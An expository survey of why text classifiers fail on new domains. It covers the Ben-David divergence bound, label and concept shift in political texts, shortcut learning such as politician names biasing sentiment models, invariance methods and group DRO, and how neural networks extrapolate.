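The divergence d compares how often two classifiers in H disagree on source texts with how often they disagree on target texts. The term ½d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. For example, if two classifiers differ only in how they treat "corrupt", and so disagree about 1% of film reviews and 20% of political posts, then ½d is at least 0.19. One could not tell from the reviews which of the two is better, but the choice changes the labels of 20% of the posts.

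The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. It is small if some classifier in H is accurate on both.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

- If h is wrong about a post, then either h* is wrong about it too, or h and h* disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on posts.
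- By the definition of d, they disagree on posts at most ½d more often than on reviews.
- If they disagree on a review, one of them is wrong about it. So their disagreement on reviews is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. With made-up values of 0.17 for the source error, 0.19 for ½d and 0.05 for λ, the model gets at most 41% of posts wrong.

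Restricting the comparison to classifiers in H matters because a stricter measure, which took the largest difference in probability over every possible set of texts, could make two samples from the same domain look entirely different. Two samples rarely share an exact sentence, so the set "all the texts in the first sample" would separate them. Ben-David and colleagues instead estimate a simpler quantity related to d by training a classifier to separate unlabelled source texts from unlabelled target texts. Their estimate is 2 × (1 − the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two groups), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it makes no errors.

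One test used reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with clothing as the target. Models trained on domains that were easier to tell apart from clothing made more errors on clothing reviews, as the theory suggests. The divergence is therefore useful for choosing between possible training sets.

The bound is a very weak guarantee. The estimated distances for books and DVDs were well above 0.5 on their own. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error in the divergence. For Ben-David and colleagues' classifiers, which used 1,600 words and phrases, and about 6,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, this term is about 9, although no error rate can exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. A large value also doesn't mean the model will fail. The word "lid" makes book and kitchen reviews easy to distinguish, but that difference doesn't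 affect a model that relies on "excellent".

The same theory covers the case where some target labels exist. Training can then minimize a mixture of the source and target errors, and the best mixture depends on how far apart the domains are and how much data each supplies. With values close to those of the clothing experiment, the theory predicts that it is best to ignore the source data once there are more than about 3,130 labelled target reviews. This holds even if the source data are unlimited, because their different distribution leaves an error that more source data can't remove.

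### When the label changes meaning

Estimating λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels to estimate it accurately would not need to adapt an old model. They assume λ is negligible for product reviews, since one classifier with high weights on positive words and low weights on negative words should work for every product. This assumption is reasonable because star ratings for both books and blenders record whether the customer was satisfied.

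The assumption that λ is small often isn't reasonable for political text. In the Kavanaugh tweets, for example, tone can be the source label and stance the target label. The source and target texts are identical, so d is zero. But tone and stance disagree on 1,858 of the 3,660 tweets, and any classifier must get one of them wrong on each of those tweets. λ is therefore at least 1,858/3,660, or about 0.51.

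Film reviews and political posts are a little different, since their texts differ too. A flexible classifier could recognize political posts by words such as "repeal" and treat "corrupt" differently in them, so λ could be small even though the word has changed its meaning. But a set H that includes such flexible classifiers also contains more pairs that agree on reviews and disagree on posts, so reducing λ this way increases d. The training program still can't determine from the labelled reviews which flexible classifier to pick.

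### Why no method can work without assumptions

No method of adaptation can guarantee accurate predictions from labelled film reviews and unlabelled posts alone. Two possible worlds could contain the same labelled reviews and the same unlabelled posts, but with the true label of every post reversed. A program receives the same data in both worlds, so it makes the same predictions. If it gets 10% of the posts wrong in the first world, it gets 90% wrong in the second, so no program can guarantee an error below 50% in both.

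Covariate shift, the assumption that a given text has the same correct label everywhere, constrains only the labels of texts that could occur in both domains. If no post could ever be a film review, both worlds satisfy the assumption, so it can't rule out the second one, however absurd that world seems.

A guarantee of the kind Ben-David and colleagues give requires both similar texts and one classifier that suits both domains. A small λ ensures only the second condition. Suppose that every post contains political words that no review contains. In either world, a classifier could get all the reviews right using film words and all the posts right using political words, so λ could be zero in both. But the reviews would not determine the weights of the political words. The Kavanaugh tweets show that similar texts aren't enough on their own either, and unlabelled posts are evidence only about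 whether the texts are similar.

Real domains aren't chosen by an adversary, and a researcher who assumes that "excellent" is praise in a new domain will usually be right. But that assumption relies on outside knowledge about language, which someone has to supply and defend for each new pair of domains.

### Political classifiers on new kinds of text

Political scientists have several times trained a classifier on one kind of political text and tested it on another. Biessmann (2016), in *Automating Political Bias Prediction*, trained bag-of-words classifiers to identify the party of a speaker in the German Bundestag. He used 22,784 speeches from one legislative period, with five parties, and 11,317 from the next, with four. The average F1 scores were 0.62 and 0.65 on held-out speeches, but 0.30 and 0.32 on sentences from the same parties' election manifestos.

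The classifier scored lower on manifestos partly because the statements were short. Half had twelve words or fewer. When Biessmann joined each party's sentences on a topic such as the economy or welfare into one long text, F1 rose to 0.86 for the first period and 0.55 for the second, though these figures rest on only 36 and 32 texts. The first figure is higher than the score on speeches, so the change from speech to manifesto did not by itself cause the classifier to fail.

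The second figure shows that length doesn't fully explain the errors. In that period the classifier assigned four of the eight long Green texts to the conservatives (CDU/CSU) and the other four to the Social Democrats, who were governing together. Biessmann suggests that the governing parties had adopted Green policies, especially on energy. If so, this was a kind of concept shift, because the same proposals were now associated with a different party.

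His counts also show a label shift. In the first period, the conservatives gave 31% of the test speeches but wrote only 17% of the manifesto sentences, while the Greens gave 13% of the speeches and wrote 31% of the sentences. A short sentence gives a classifier little evidence, so the party shares in the training data have more influence on its answer. The classifier attributed 38% of the sentences to the conservatives, more than twice their true share, and recognized only a fifth of the Green ones. Saerens and colleagues' correction would multiply the odds of "Green" against "conservative" by about 4.4 for every sentence. It's hard to know how much this would raise the F1 score, but the correction is easy to apply when the true shares are known, as they are for manifestos.

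Other studies report similar results. Biessmann cites an earlier study of the US Congress in which classifiers trained on one chamber did significantly worse on the other. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) describes two more. In a 2013 paper by Cohen and Ruths, accuracy in classifying the political orientation of Twitter users was over 90% for politicians and politically vocal users but barely 65% for ordinary ones. In 2017, Yan, Lavoie and Das found that classifiers transferred very poorly between congressional records, media websites and wikis, and attributed this to fundamental differences in the data as well as to technical limits.

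Volf and Simko ran the largest of these comparisons. They collected twelve English-language datasets labelled as left, centre or right (some had no centre label), including news articles, tweets, party platforms, podcast descriptions and statements written by GPT-4. They fine-tuned language models either on one dataset at a time or on all but one. The all-but-one test excluded two datasets that overlapped with another. They also classified texts as political or not political. The table gives average F1 scores. POLITICS is a language model with extra pretraining on political news, and DeBERTa is a newer relative of BERT.

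| Task and training data | Model | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning, one dataset with a centre class | POLITICS | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Leaning, one dataset without a centre class | POLITICS | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Leaning, all but one | POLITICS | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Leaning, all but one, with more data and tuning | DeBERTa large | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Political or not, all but one | BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 |

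Training on nine datasets instead of one clearly helps, but it doesn't close the gap. The scores in the "all but one" rows are inflated, because Volf and Simko saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that did best on data from the left-out dataset. A user with no labels from the new domain couldn't choose a version this way.

The texts in the last row varied even more, since this collection added recipes, film summaries and restaurant reviews, yet the models lost only a few points. Large changes in the inputs therefore do little harm when the same words indicate the correct label in every kind of text, as "senator" and "election" presumably do for whether a text is political.

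Leaning is harder partly because the datasets label it in different ways. Most of the news articles are labeled with the rating of the outlet that published them, the tweets are labeled with their author's party, and GPT-4 was asked to write statements with a given leaning. A moderate article in a conservative newspaper counts as right-wing when labeled by outlet, but might not under another rule. So λ is probably well above zero for many pairs of datasets, and no correction of the inputs could bring the scores back to 0.8.

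The most encouraging result comes from Schneider, Steuber and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology Prediction of German Political Texts*. They trained thirteen language models on Bundestag speeches and on party answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, an official questionnaire that helps German voters compare parties. They labeled the speeches using stenographers' notes of which parties applauded or heckled. To bring the training texts closer to other domains, they had another language model rewrite each text in five styles, including those of a child, an eloquent speaker and a social media post, which expanded the training data to 570,416 examples.

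They then tested the three best models on tweets by members of the Bundestag, with equal numbers from six parties. The best model reached an accuracy of 86.4%, but only on tweets of at least 100 words. On short tweets, accuracy was between 50% and 65%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Accuracy rose with tweet length, with a correlation of at least 0.96. Since most tweets are short, the lower range is a better guide to the accuracy a user would get.

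Schneider and colleagues placed each newspaper article on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right) and compared the average for each of 33 outlets with the public's rating of that outlet. The best model was off by 0.185 on average. The error fell to 0.172 after they adjusted the parties' positions on the scale to fit these same newspapers, so 0.185 is the fairer test result. Averaging over thousands of articles also hides many errors on individual articles. For example, one of their models rated Proudhon's anarchist slogan "Property is theft" as strongly right-wing, at 0.78.

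A German version of DeBERTa scored highest on the original kind of text, at 0.84, but came only third on newspapers. The model that did best on newspapers had scored 0.75 on the original test. A model's score on one kind of text is therefore a poor basis for choosing it for use on another.

### A test of five repairs

Chen, Card and Jurafsky (2022), in *Modular Domain Adaptation*, compared several repairs under realistic conditions. In their setting, one group trains a model but can't share its data, perhaps for copyright reasons, and another group wants to use the model on new texts but can label only a few. One of their tests uses five sentiment collections: tweets about airlines, general tweets, book reviews, long film reviews and short sentences from film reviews. They trained on four collections and tested on the fifth, leaving out each in turn. The table gives average accuracy on the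 left-out collection for logistic regression on bags of words and for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT.

| Repair | What it needs from the new domain | Logistic regression | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| Label frequencies | 250 labelled texts | 0.690 | 0.819 |
| Label frequencies and word normalization | 250 labelled texts, plus unlabelled ones | 0.700 | not tested |
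| Fine-tuning | 250 labelled texts | not tested | 0.831 |
| Deep residualization | Nothing | 0.648 | 0.817 |
| Gradient reversal | Nothing | 0.638 | 0.684 |

The label-frequency repair changes the starting point of each prediction. In the word-weight model from the introduction, the sum of the weights starts at zero. Chen and colleagues start it at the log of the odds of "positive" in the text's domain. If a quarter of posts are positive, the sum starts at log(1/3), or −1.1, which multiplies the odds by a third, as the label-shift correction did. Unlike that correction, the repair also uses this formula in training. The word weights then don't have to account for airline tweets being mostly complaints, so they can describe what words add to the local average. To use the model on a new domain, the analyst estimates the share of each label from 250 labelled texts and puts it into the formula,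 with no further training.

RoBERTa scored 0.819 whether the shares were known exactly or estimated from 250 labels, so 250 labels were enough for this purpose. They are less adequate for measuring opinion, where sampling error in the shares matters directly. This repair corrects for a change in the labels, although researchers usually describe the problem as a change in the inputs.

Word normalization adjusts the inputs. A text usually gets a 1 for each word it contains and a 0 for each word it lacks. The method subtracts from that value the share of the domain's texts that contain the word. If 90% of posts about a law contain "law", its presence counts as 0.1 and its absence as −0.9, so a word that everyone uses has little effect on the comparison between posts. The method needs no labels, and it added one point to the accuracy of logistic regression.

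Fine-tuning, which continues training RoBERTa on the 250 labelled texts and can change any of its weights, gave the best result. But it needs more computing power and access to the model itself, and it leaves each research group with a slightly different model, which makes studies harder to compare. Old labels from other domains are still of some use. On a different task, Chen and colleagues found that a model already trained for that task in another domain was a much better starting point than a general language model, even with 1,000 labelled texts.

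The gains are modest. Adjusting for label frequencies removed about 14% of RoBERTa's errors on new domains, and fine-tuning removed about 20%. Switching from logistic regression to RoBERTa, without any repair, removed 40% of errors. On this evidence, an analyst with limited time would do better to replace an old model than to adapt it.

### Why removing domain information can hurt

The last two rows of the table come from methods meant to stop a model from depending on the domain. Gradient reversal gives the network a second task, predicting which collection a text came from. Training would normally adjust the network's internal representation of the text to make this prediction easier. Gradient reversal flips the sign of that adjustment, so the representation reveals less about the domain while the network is still trained to predict sentiment from it. The aim is to keep only features that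 predict sentiment in every domain, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell by more than ten points.

One likely reason is that the domain is informative about the label. Suppose that 80% of the texts in one collection are positive and 20% in another, and that the representation contains no information about which collection a text came from. A classifier that uses this representation must label the same fraction r of texts positive in both collections. Its error rate is at least |0.8 − r| in the first and at least |r − 0.2| in the second, and these add up to at least 0.6. The classifier is therefore wrong at least 30% of the time on average across the two collections, even if the sentiment of every text is clear.

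Another of Chen and colleagues' datasets fits this explanation. It consists of news articles on six political issues, labelled by which of fifteen "frames" they use, such as "crime and punishment" or "capacity and resources". The frames are correlated with the issues. For example, articles about climate change discuss resources much more than crime. Gradient reversal cut RoBERTa's accuracy on new issues from 0.599 to 0.202, which is worse than always guessing the most common frame (0.276).

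Gradient reversal was also at a disadvantage because it used no data from the new domain. It trained the network to represent the training collections similarly, but that doesn't guarantee the network will represent a new collection the same way. Other versions of the method use unlabelled texts from the new domain, and this test did not measure how well they work.

In deep residualization, one part of the model learns to predict the label from the name of the collection alone, and the rest learns to predict the remainder from the text. For a new domain, the user sets the first part to zero. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on sentiment to 0.817 without any labels from the new domain, but it did not help logistic regression and slightly lowered RoBERTa's score on the news frames. Gradient reversal also helped in some cases, such as Amazon reviews of different product types, where it raised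 logistic regression's score from 0.672 to 0.709.

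## The view that the model learned cues that hold only in its training data

A model may fail outside its source domain because it relies on a cue that predicted the label there for reasons that don't hold anywhere else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a shortcut, meaning a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Most of the repairs discussed so far start instead from a difference between two sets of texts.

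The simplest demonstration in "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. That shape was the intended rule could not be determined from the pictures alone. The network learned to use position, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

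Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

### A politician's name as a shortcut

In an invented set of 1,000 political texts, half are negative. A politician called Moreau appears in 90% of the negative texts and 10% of the positive ones, perhaps because they date from the months of a scandal. If the name and the other words are independent once the label is known, the right weight for "Moreau" in the word-weight model is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2. In this example, "thoughtful" also has a weight of 1.2, "honest" 0.8, and the remaining words zero.

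| Text | Sum of weights | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|
| "Moreau arrived in Lyon on Tuesday" | −2.2 | 0.10 |
| "Moreau gave a thoughtful speech" | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| "Moreau gave a thoughtful, honest speech" | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| "The minister gave a thoughtful, honest speech" | 2.0 | 0.88 |

The model labels a neutral report of a train journey negative with 90% confidence, and two words of praise don't outweigh the name.

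An ordinary test won't reveal this. A rule that calls a text negative if it contains the name, and positive otherwise, gets 90% of the source texts right, which is better than the 82.9% that Pang and colleagues reached on film reviews with thousands of word weights. If the name is equally common in positive and negative texts in the target domain, the same rule is right half the time.

Learning the name also slows the learning of better cues. In this model, each training text changes the weights of its words in proportion to the gap between the correct label and the prediction. At the start the prediction is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. Once the name has a weight of −2.2, the prediction for an otherwise unremarkable negative text about Moreau is 0.10, and the weights of its other words change only a fifth as much as they did at the start. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that the usual training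 objective encourages neural networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. They also argue that bigger datasets don't solve the problem. More texts from the months of the scandal would contain the same pattern.

This failure can occur without any text's correct label changing, so it is compatible with covariate shift. Importance weighting could help by giving more weight to the 50 positive texts that mention Moreau.

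### Named politicians in a Polish sentiment model

Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2025), in *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models*, tested a model from their own laboratory for this effect. The model scores Polish text from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). Its training data came from 10,000 social media texts, mostly political, each rated by five of 20 annotators. On held-out texts, its scores correlated at 0.87 with the annotators' ratings, which most users would take as a sign that the model was sound.

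The researchers gave the model the names of 24 well-known politicians, first alone and then inside neutral and political sentences. The scores ranged from 42.3 to 56.6, although they should have been about equal because a name has no tone. Politicians from the Civic Coalition (Koalicja Obywatelska), then in opposition, scored 5.8 points higher on average than those from the ruling United Right (Zjednoczona Prawica), after adjusting for gender.

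To find the source, the researchers deleted the 459 training texts that mentioned these politicians (under 6% of the total) and retrained the model.

| Input | Variance explained by party and gender: original | After deletion | Civic Coalition's lead over the ruling party: original | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names alone | 66.5% | 42.1% | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| Neutral sentences | 52.0% | 22.4% | 3.7 | 0.9 |
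| Political sentences | 66.2% | 10.4% | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The percentages are inflated because the regressions used five predictors for only 22 politicians, two of them women. With so few people, five predictors would explain a fair amount of variance by chance. Adjusting for this lowers the original figures to 55%, 37% and 56%. After the deletion, the adjusted figures for the two kinds of sentence are below zero, so party and gender explained no more than chance would.

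Plisiecki and colleagues blame the annotators, who they think rated texts about politicians partly by their own politics, though they were told to rate the emotion in the text. They argue in part that the average rating of the texts mentioning a politician did not account for the model's score for that politician. But that average mixes the real tone of the texts with any prejudice in the ratings, so it can't separate the two. The deletion can't separate them either, because it removed the texts and their ratings together. A cleaner test would be to have new annotators rate the same texts with the names hidden.

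A survey of the annotators was inconclusive. Plisiecki and colleagues (2024) report in the study's preprint that 15 of the 20 replied, and all 15 supported the freedom of gay people to live as they wish. If progressive views had caused the bias, the most conservative party, Konfederacja, should have scored badly, but it scored about 6 points above the ruling party. The researchers suggest that the annotators may have disliked the government more than they disliked conservatives.

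Whatever the cause, a user who compared the tone of posts about the two parties would find a difference that came partly from the names. This happened on Polish political text, the kind the model was built for.

### Swapping names in language models

Larger models have the same weakness. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news. One sentence says that X "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict". They kept only sentences in which changing the name would not make the statement false or ungrammatical, so the sentiment towards X should not depend on who X is.

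They measured inconsistency with entropy. For each sentence, p is the share of names for which the model gives a particular answer ("positive", "negative" or "neutral"). The entropy is minus the sum of p × log p over the three answers, and the inconsistency score is the average entropy over all sentences. A model whose answer never changes with the name scores zero. If the model answers "positive" for 90% of the names in a sentence and "neutral" for the rest, the entropy for that sentence is 0.47 with logarithms to base 2.

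All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages. They tended to rate sentences about left-wing and centrist politicians higher, and those about right-wing and far-right politicians lower. The larger Llama 3 and Qwen models were more accurate than the smaller ones but also more biased, so broad pretraining had not removed this shortcut. (The models, which include GPT-4o mini, are well behind current ones.)

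Replacing each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country made the models more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. This is an easy fix for an analyst measuring tone, but it can remove evidence of stance. The tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane Republican candidate counts against Donald Trump only if the reader knows the two were rivals, which invented names would hide.

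### When the training data don't choose between cues

In the invented example, the name helps predict the source labels, so the most accurate model for that source has to use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls cases like this structural failures. One of its examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The paper argues that many failures are instead caused by underspecification, which means that the training procedure could return many models with equally good test scores, and nothing in the data favours the one that would work elsewhere.

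The word-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose that "Moreau" and "scandal" always occur together in the training texts. Only the sum of their weights then affects predictions on those texts. If the best sum is −2.2, either word could have all of it, or they could share it. Plain gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights in small steps, changes both weights by the same amount at every step because the words appear in the same texts. The difference between the weights therefore never changes from its random starting value. Models that divide the sum differently get identical test scores, but for a neutral post that mentions Moreau and no scandal, their probability of "positive" could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50.

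D'Amour and colleagues showed that real networks behave this way. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

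They also made 100 versions of BERT by pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. To look for a gender shortcut, they compared each version's rating for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating when "a man" replaced "a woman", and repeated this for many professions. They then correlated these gaps with the share of women in each profession. The correlation was about 0.3 in some versions and 0.7 in others, although all 100 had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90. A version's test score was only weakly related to its reliance on gender, with a rank correlation of 0.21.

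Models trained identically except for their random seeds have different defects, so shortcuts don't come only from a conflict between the source data and the intended use. This means a model can avoid a shortcut without losing accuracy in the source domain. An analyst could train twenty sentiment models with different seeds and keep the one whose scores change least when names are swapped. But this works only for shortcuts that someone has thought to test for.

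Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability research could eventually find the other cues by looking inside the model, but they also describe an obstacle. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor. A unit that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender, and no example from the training data can show which. Telling them apart requires texts in which only one is present, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

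### Learning only cues that hold everywhere

If the training texts come from several sources, a shortcut may be strong in one and weak in another. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They call each source an environment, which could be a newspaper, a year or a country. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns a text into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a label. As *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) sets out the definition, the combination is invariant if the same w is the best possible classifier on those features in every training environment. The method looks for the most accurate combination that meets this condition:

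minimize over Φ and w: the sum over environments e of Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimizes Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every training environment e

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w.

Suppose Moreau's name appears in 90% of negative and 10% of positive texts in one newspaper, and in 70% of negative and 30% of positive texts in another. The best weight for the name is log(0.1/0.9), or −2.2, in the first newspaper and −0.85 in the second. No single weight is best in both, so a representation that keeps the name as a feature violates the condition. "Dreadful" appears in 40% of negative and 5% of positive texts in both newspapers, so its best weight is always −2.1 and the method can keep it. Ordinary training on the pooled texts would give the name an intermediate weight of about −1.4.

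Solving this problem exactly is generally infeasible, because checking the condition for each candidate Φ means solving another optimization problem in every environment. In practice, training uses an approximation that penalizes violations. The original paper's main guarantee, as summarized in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), is that if Φ and w are both linear and the training environments are diverse enough, an invariant predictor stays invariant in all environments, including new ones. The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks, which are not linear.

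### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) works more directly, by minimizing the average loss of whichever group of training texts currently has the highest loss. The analyst defines the groups before training. For the 1,000 invented texts, each natural group is a combination of the label and whether the name appears. The table compares the rule that uses only the name with a model that ignores the name and gets 83% right in every group.

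| Group | Texts | Name-only rule | Model that ignores the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, with name | 450 | 100% | 83% |
| Positive, with name | 50 | 0% | 83% |
| Negative, without name | 50 | 0% | 83% |
| Positive, without name | 450 | 100% | 83% |
| All texts | 1,000 | 90% | 83% |

Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick the name-only rule. Someone choosing by the worst group would pick the other model.

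Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this objective fails when applied naively to large networks. Such a network can fit every training example, so its training loss is near zero in all groups and the objective has almost nothing to improve. The network still does badly on new examples from the rare groups. The method worked once they put a stronger penalty on large weights or stopped training early. Accuracy in the worst group then rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

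Neither method needs texts from the target domain, but both require more of the source data than ordinary training does. Invariant risk minimization needs labelled texts from several environments, with a record of each text's environment. Group DRO needs a group label for every training text, so someone must already suspect the shortcut. It also needs enough texts in the rare groups. Fifty is not many, since the bound from the introduction gives a 95% margin of about 19 points for an accuracy measured on 50 fresh texts.

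### The comparison with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four people who proposed invariant risk minimization, later compared methods of this kind with ordinary training on pooled data. Their paper, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), found that ordinary training was hard to beat when every method was tuned fairly.

The strength of the invariance penalty has to be tuned. Picking the strength that does best on the target uses target labels, the same flaw that inflated Volf and Simko's scores on left-out datasets. But picking it by accuracy on source data rewards the shortcut that the penalty is meant to discourage, because the shortcut improves accuracy there. In the table above, selecting by source accuracy would favour the name-only rule by seven points.

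The condition can also fail to exclude shortcuts. A name that is equally predictive in every training environment meets it, and so can a combination of two shortcuts that each violate it alone, say Moreau's name and a hashtag. In the first newspaper, the name appears in 90% of negative and 10% of positive texts, and the hashtag in 70% and 30%. In the second, the figures for the two cues are swapped. Suppose Φ counts how many of the two cues a text contains, and the cues are independent given the label. In both newspapers, 63% of negative texts then contain both cues, 34% one and 3% neither, and the positive texts have the reverse pattern. The best classifier on this count is the same in both, so Φ meets the condition even though it uses only shortcuts. The classifier is right 80% of the time in these two newspapers and 50% of the time in a third where neither cue is related to the label.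 If the third newspaper were added to the training data, Φ would no longer meet the condition, but a model with thousands of possible cues may need many more environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse when invariance methods fail in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020).

Supporters of these methods can fairly reply that average accuracy hides the damage a shortcut does. The name-only rule beats the other model on average but gets every positive text about Moreau wrong, and a political analyst may care most about those texts. The results of Sagawa and colleagues support this reply for groups that someone can name in advance. They offer weaker support for invariant risk minimization, which appeals to people because nobody has to name the shortcut. Its supporters can also say, correctly, that its guarantee always required diverse environments, so a failure with two or three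 doesn't refute it. But most people who train a sentiment model have at most three environments.

Invariance methods can remove cues that vary within the training data, but they can't detect a cue that is stable across all film reviews and changes its meaning in politics. A research group could split its film reviews by critic, year or genre and treat these as environments, but "corrupt" may well be a negative word for every critic in every year. Its weight would then pass the invariance test and still mislead the analyst about the repeal post.

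### Hiding the words from the model

A more recent fix for sentiment models is to withhold the cue. In *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction*, Plisiecki (2026) built a model that is never given the words of a text. A separate step replaces each word with numbers for its emotional content, and a program maps the grammatical links between the words. The network predicts the emotion of the whole text from these numbers and links. Unlike group DRO, this method doesn't require anyone to list the possible biases first.

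On the Polish texts, the model's scores correlated at 0.72 with the annotators' ratings, compared with 0.88 for a standard fine-tuned model and 0.57 for a lexicon. Party and gender explained 8% to 14% of the variance in its scores for the politicians, which was not statistically significant. For names alone, however, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap between the parties as large as the original one. Plisiecki calls this test inconclusive, though a further test rejected the hypothesis that the new model was as biased as the old one.

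The model also picked up a shortcut. A version trained on English sentences apparently learned that "not" lowers a sentence's score, whatever the word applies to. On a scale where higher is more positive, it gave "I am happy" 0.68 and "I am not happy" 0.43. But it also gave "I am happy, and tall" 0.69 and "I am happy, and not tall" only 0.43. Geirhos and colleagues mention a similar case in BERT, which did better than chance at picking the correct line of argument just by detecting the word "not".

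## The view that past data cannot show what lies beyond it

A model that uses no shortcuts can still fail on new inputs, because its training data may be consistent with many different answers for them. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs beyond the range or support of the training data, where the support is the set of inputs that could have appeared in it. A model's predictions for such inputs depend largely on how its designers built it.

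### Four predictions for one point

Suppose someone trains several models on many examples of y = x² with x between 0 and 1, then uses them to predict y at x = 3. The right answer is 9.

A decision tree sorts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether x is above 0.9, until it reaches a small group of training examples. It then predicts the average label in that group. No training label is above 1, so no prediction can be either, and the tree predicts the same value at x = 3 as at x = 1.

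A neural network of the common ReLU type adds up many simple units. Each unit is zero on one side of some point and a sloping straight line on the other. With two units, the network could approximate the curve as

f(x) = 0.5x + max(0, x − 0.5)

This function equals x² at 0, 0.5 and 1, and it gives 4 at x = 3. With more units the fit improves, and the slope at the edge of the data approaches 2, the slope of x² at x = 1. If no unit bends the line after that point, the prediction at x = 3 approaches 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

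Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of trained networks follow straight lines outside the training range. They proved this for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, along any direction away from the origin. In experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variance in the predictions almost immediately outside the training range. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

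The networks could continue a straight-line function beyond the training data only if the training inputs covered every direction from the origin. They made much larger errors if one input had stayed constant throughout training. This is often the case for text models. If no training review contains "repeal", for example, the film-review model's input for that word never changes during training.

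Other networks' predictions move towards a single answer as inputs get further from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They measured a new dataset's distance from the training data by how easily a small classifier could tell the two apart, a test Ben-David and colleagues also used. The greater the distance, the closer the networks' predictions came to the best constant answer, which is the one that minimizes the average training loss when the input is ignored. For squared error, that is the average label, which for x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3.

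| Model | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| True value | 9 |
| ReLU network that continues its last slope | 5 |
| Decision tree | At most 1 |
| Network that returns to the average label | 0.33 |

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the network's later layers. The output then depends mostly on constants that the network adds regardless of the input, and these constants roughly encode the average answer. This probably explains why their results differ from those of Xu and colleagues. The network already responds to x, so its response keeps growing as x grows, but a strange image or text may differ from the training data in ways that the weights barely respond to.

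The word-weight model from the introduction also returns to a constant. If it knows none of the words in a post, its probability of "positive" is 0.5, the share of positive reviews in its balanced training data. This makes the model suitably cautious about a post in Finnish. It doesn't help with the repeal post, which contains several familiar words. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including inputs that someone had designed to fool the network, and they don't claim to know exactly when the pattern holds. (High confidence far from the training data is a separate problem, which matters for recognising single unfamiliar inputs.)

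Designers can use the drift by choosing what the constant answer will be. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the most common label has a share p, always choosing it gives an average reward of p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. This is negative if p is below 0.8, so for most datasets the best constant answer is to abstain. A network that drifts towards this answer will decline to label unfamiliar inputs.

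Some models would predict 9. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network built from quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function well, although a four-layer one did not. But someone had to choose those units, and nothing in the training data supported that choice. If the quantity followed x² up to 1 and then levelled off, the training examples would be the same and the decision tree would be right.

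### Whether all learning is extrapolation

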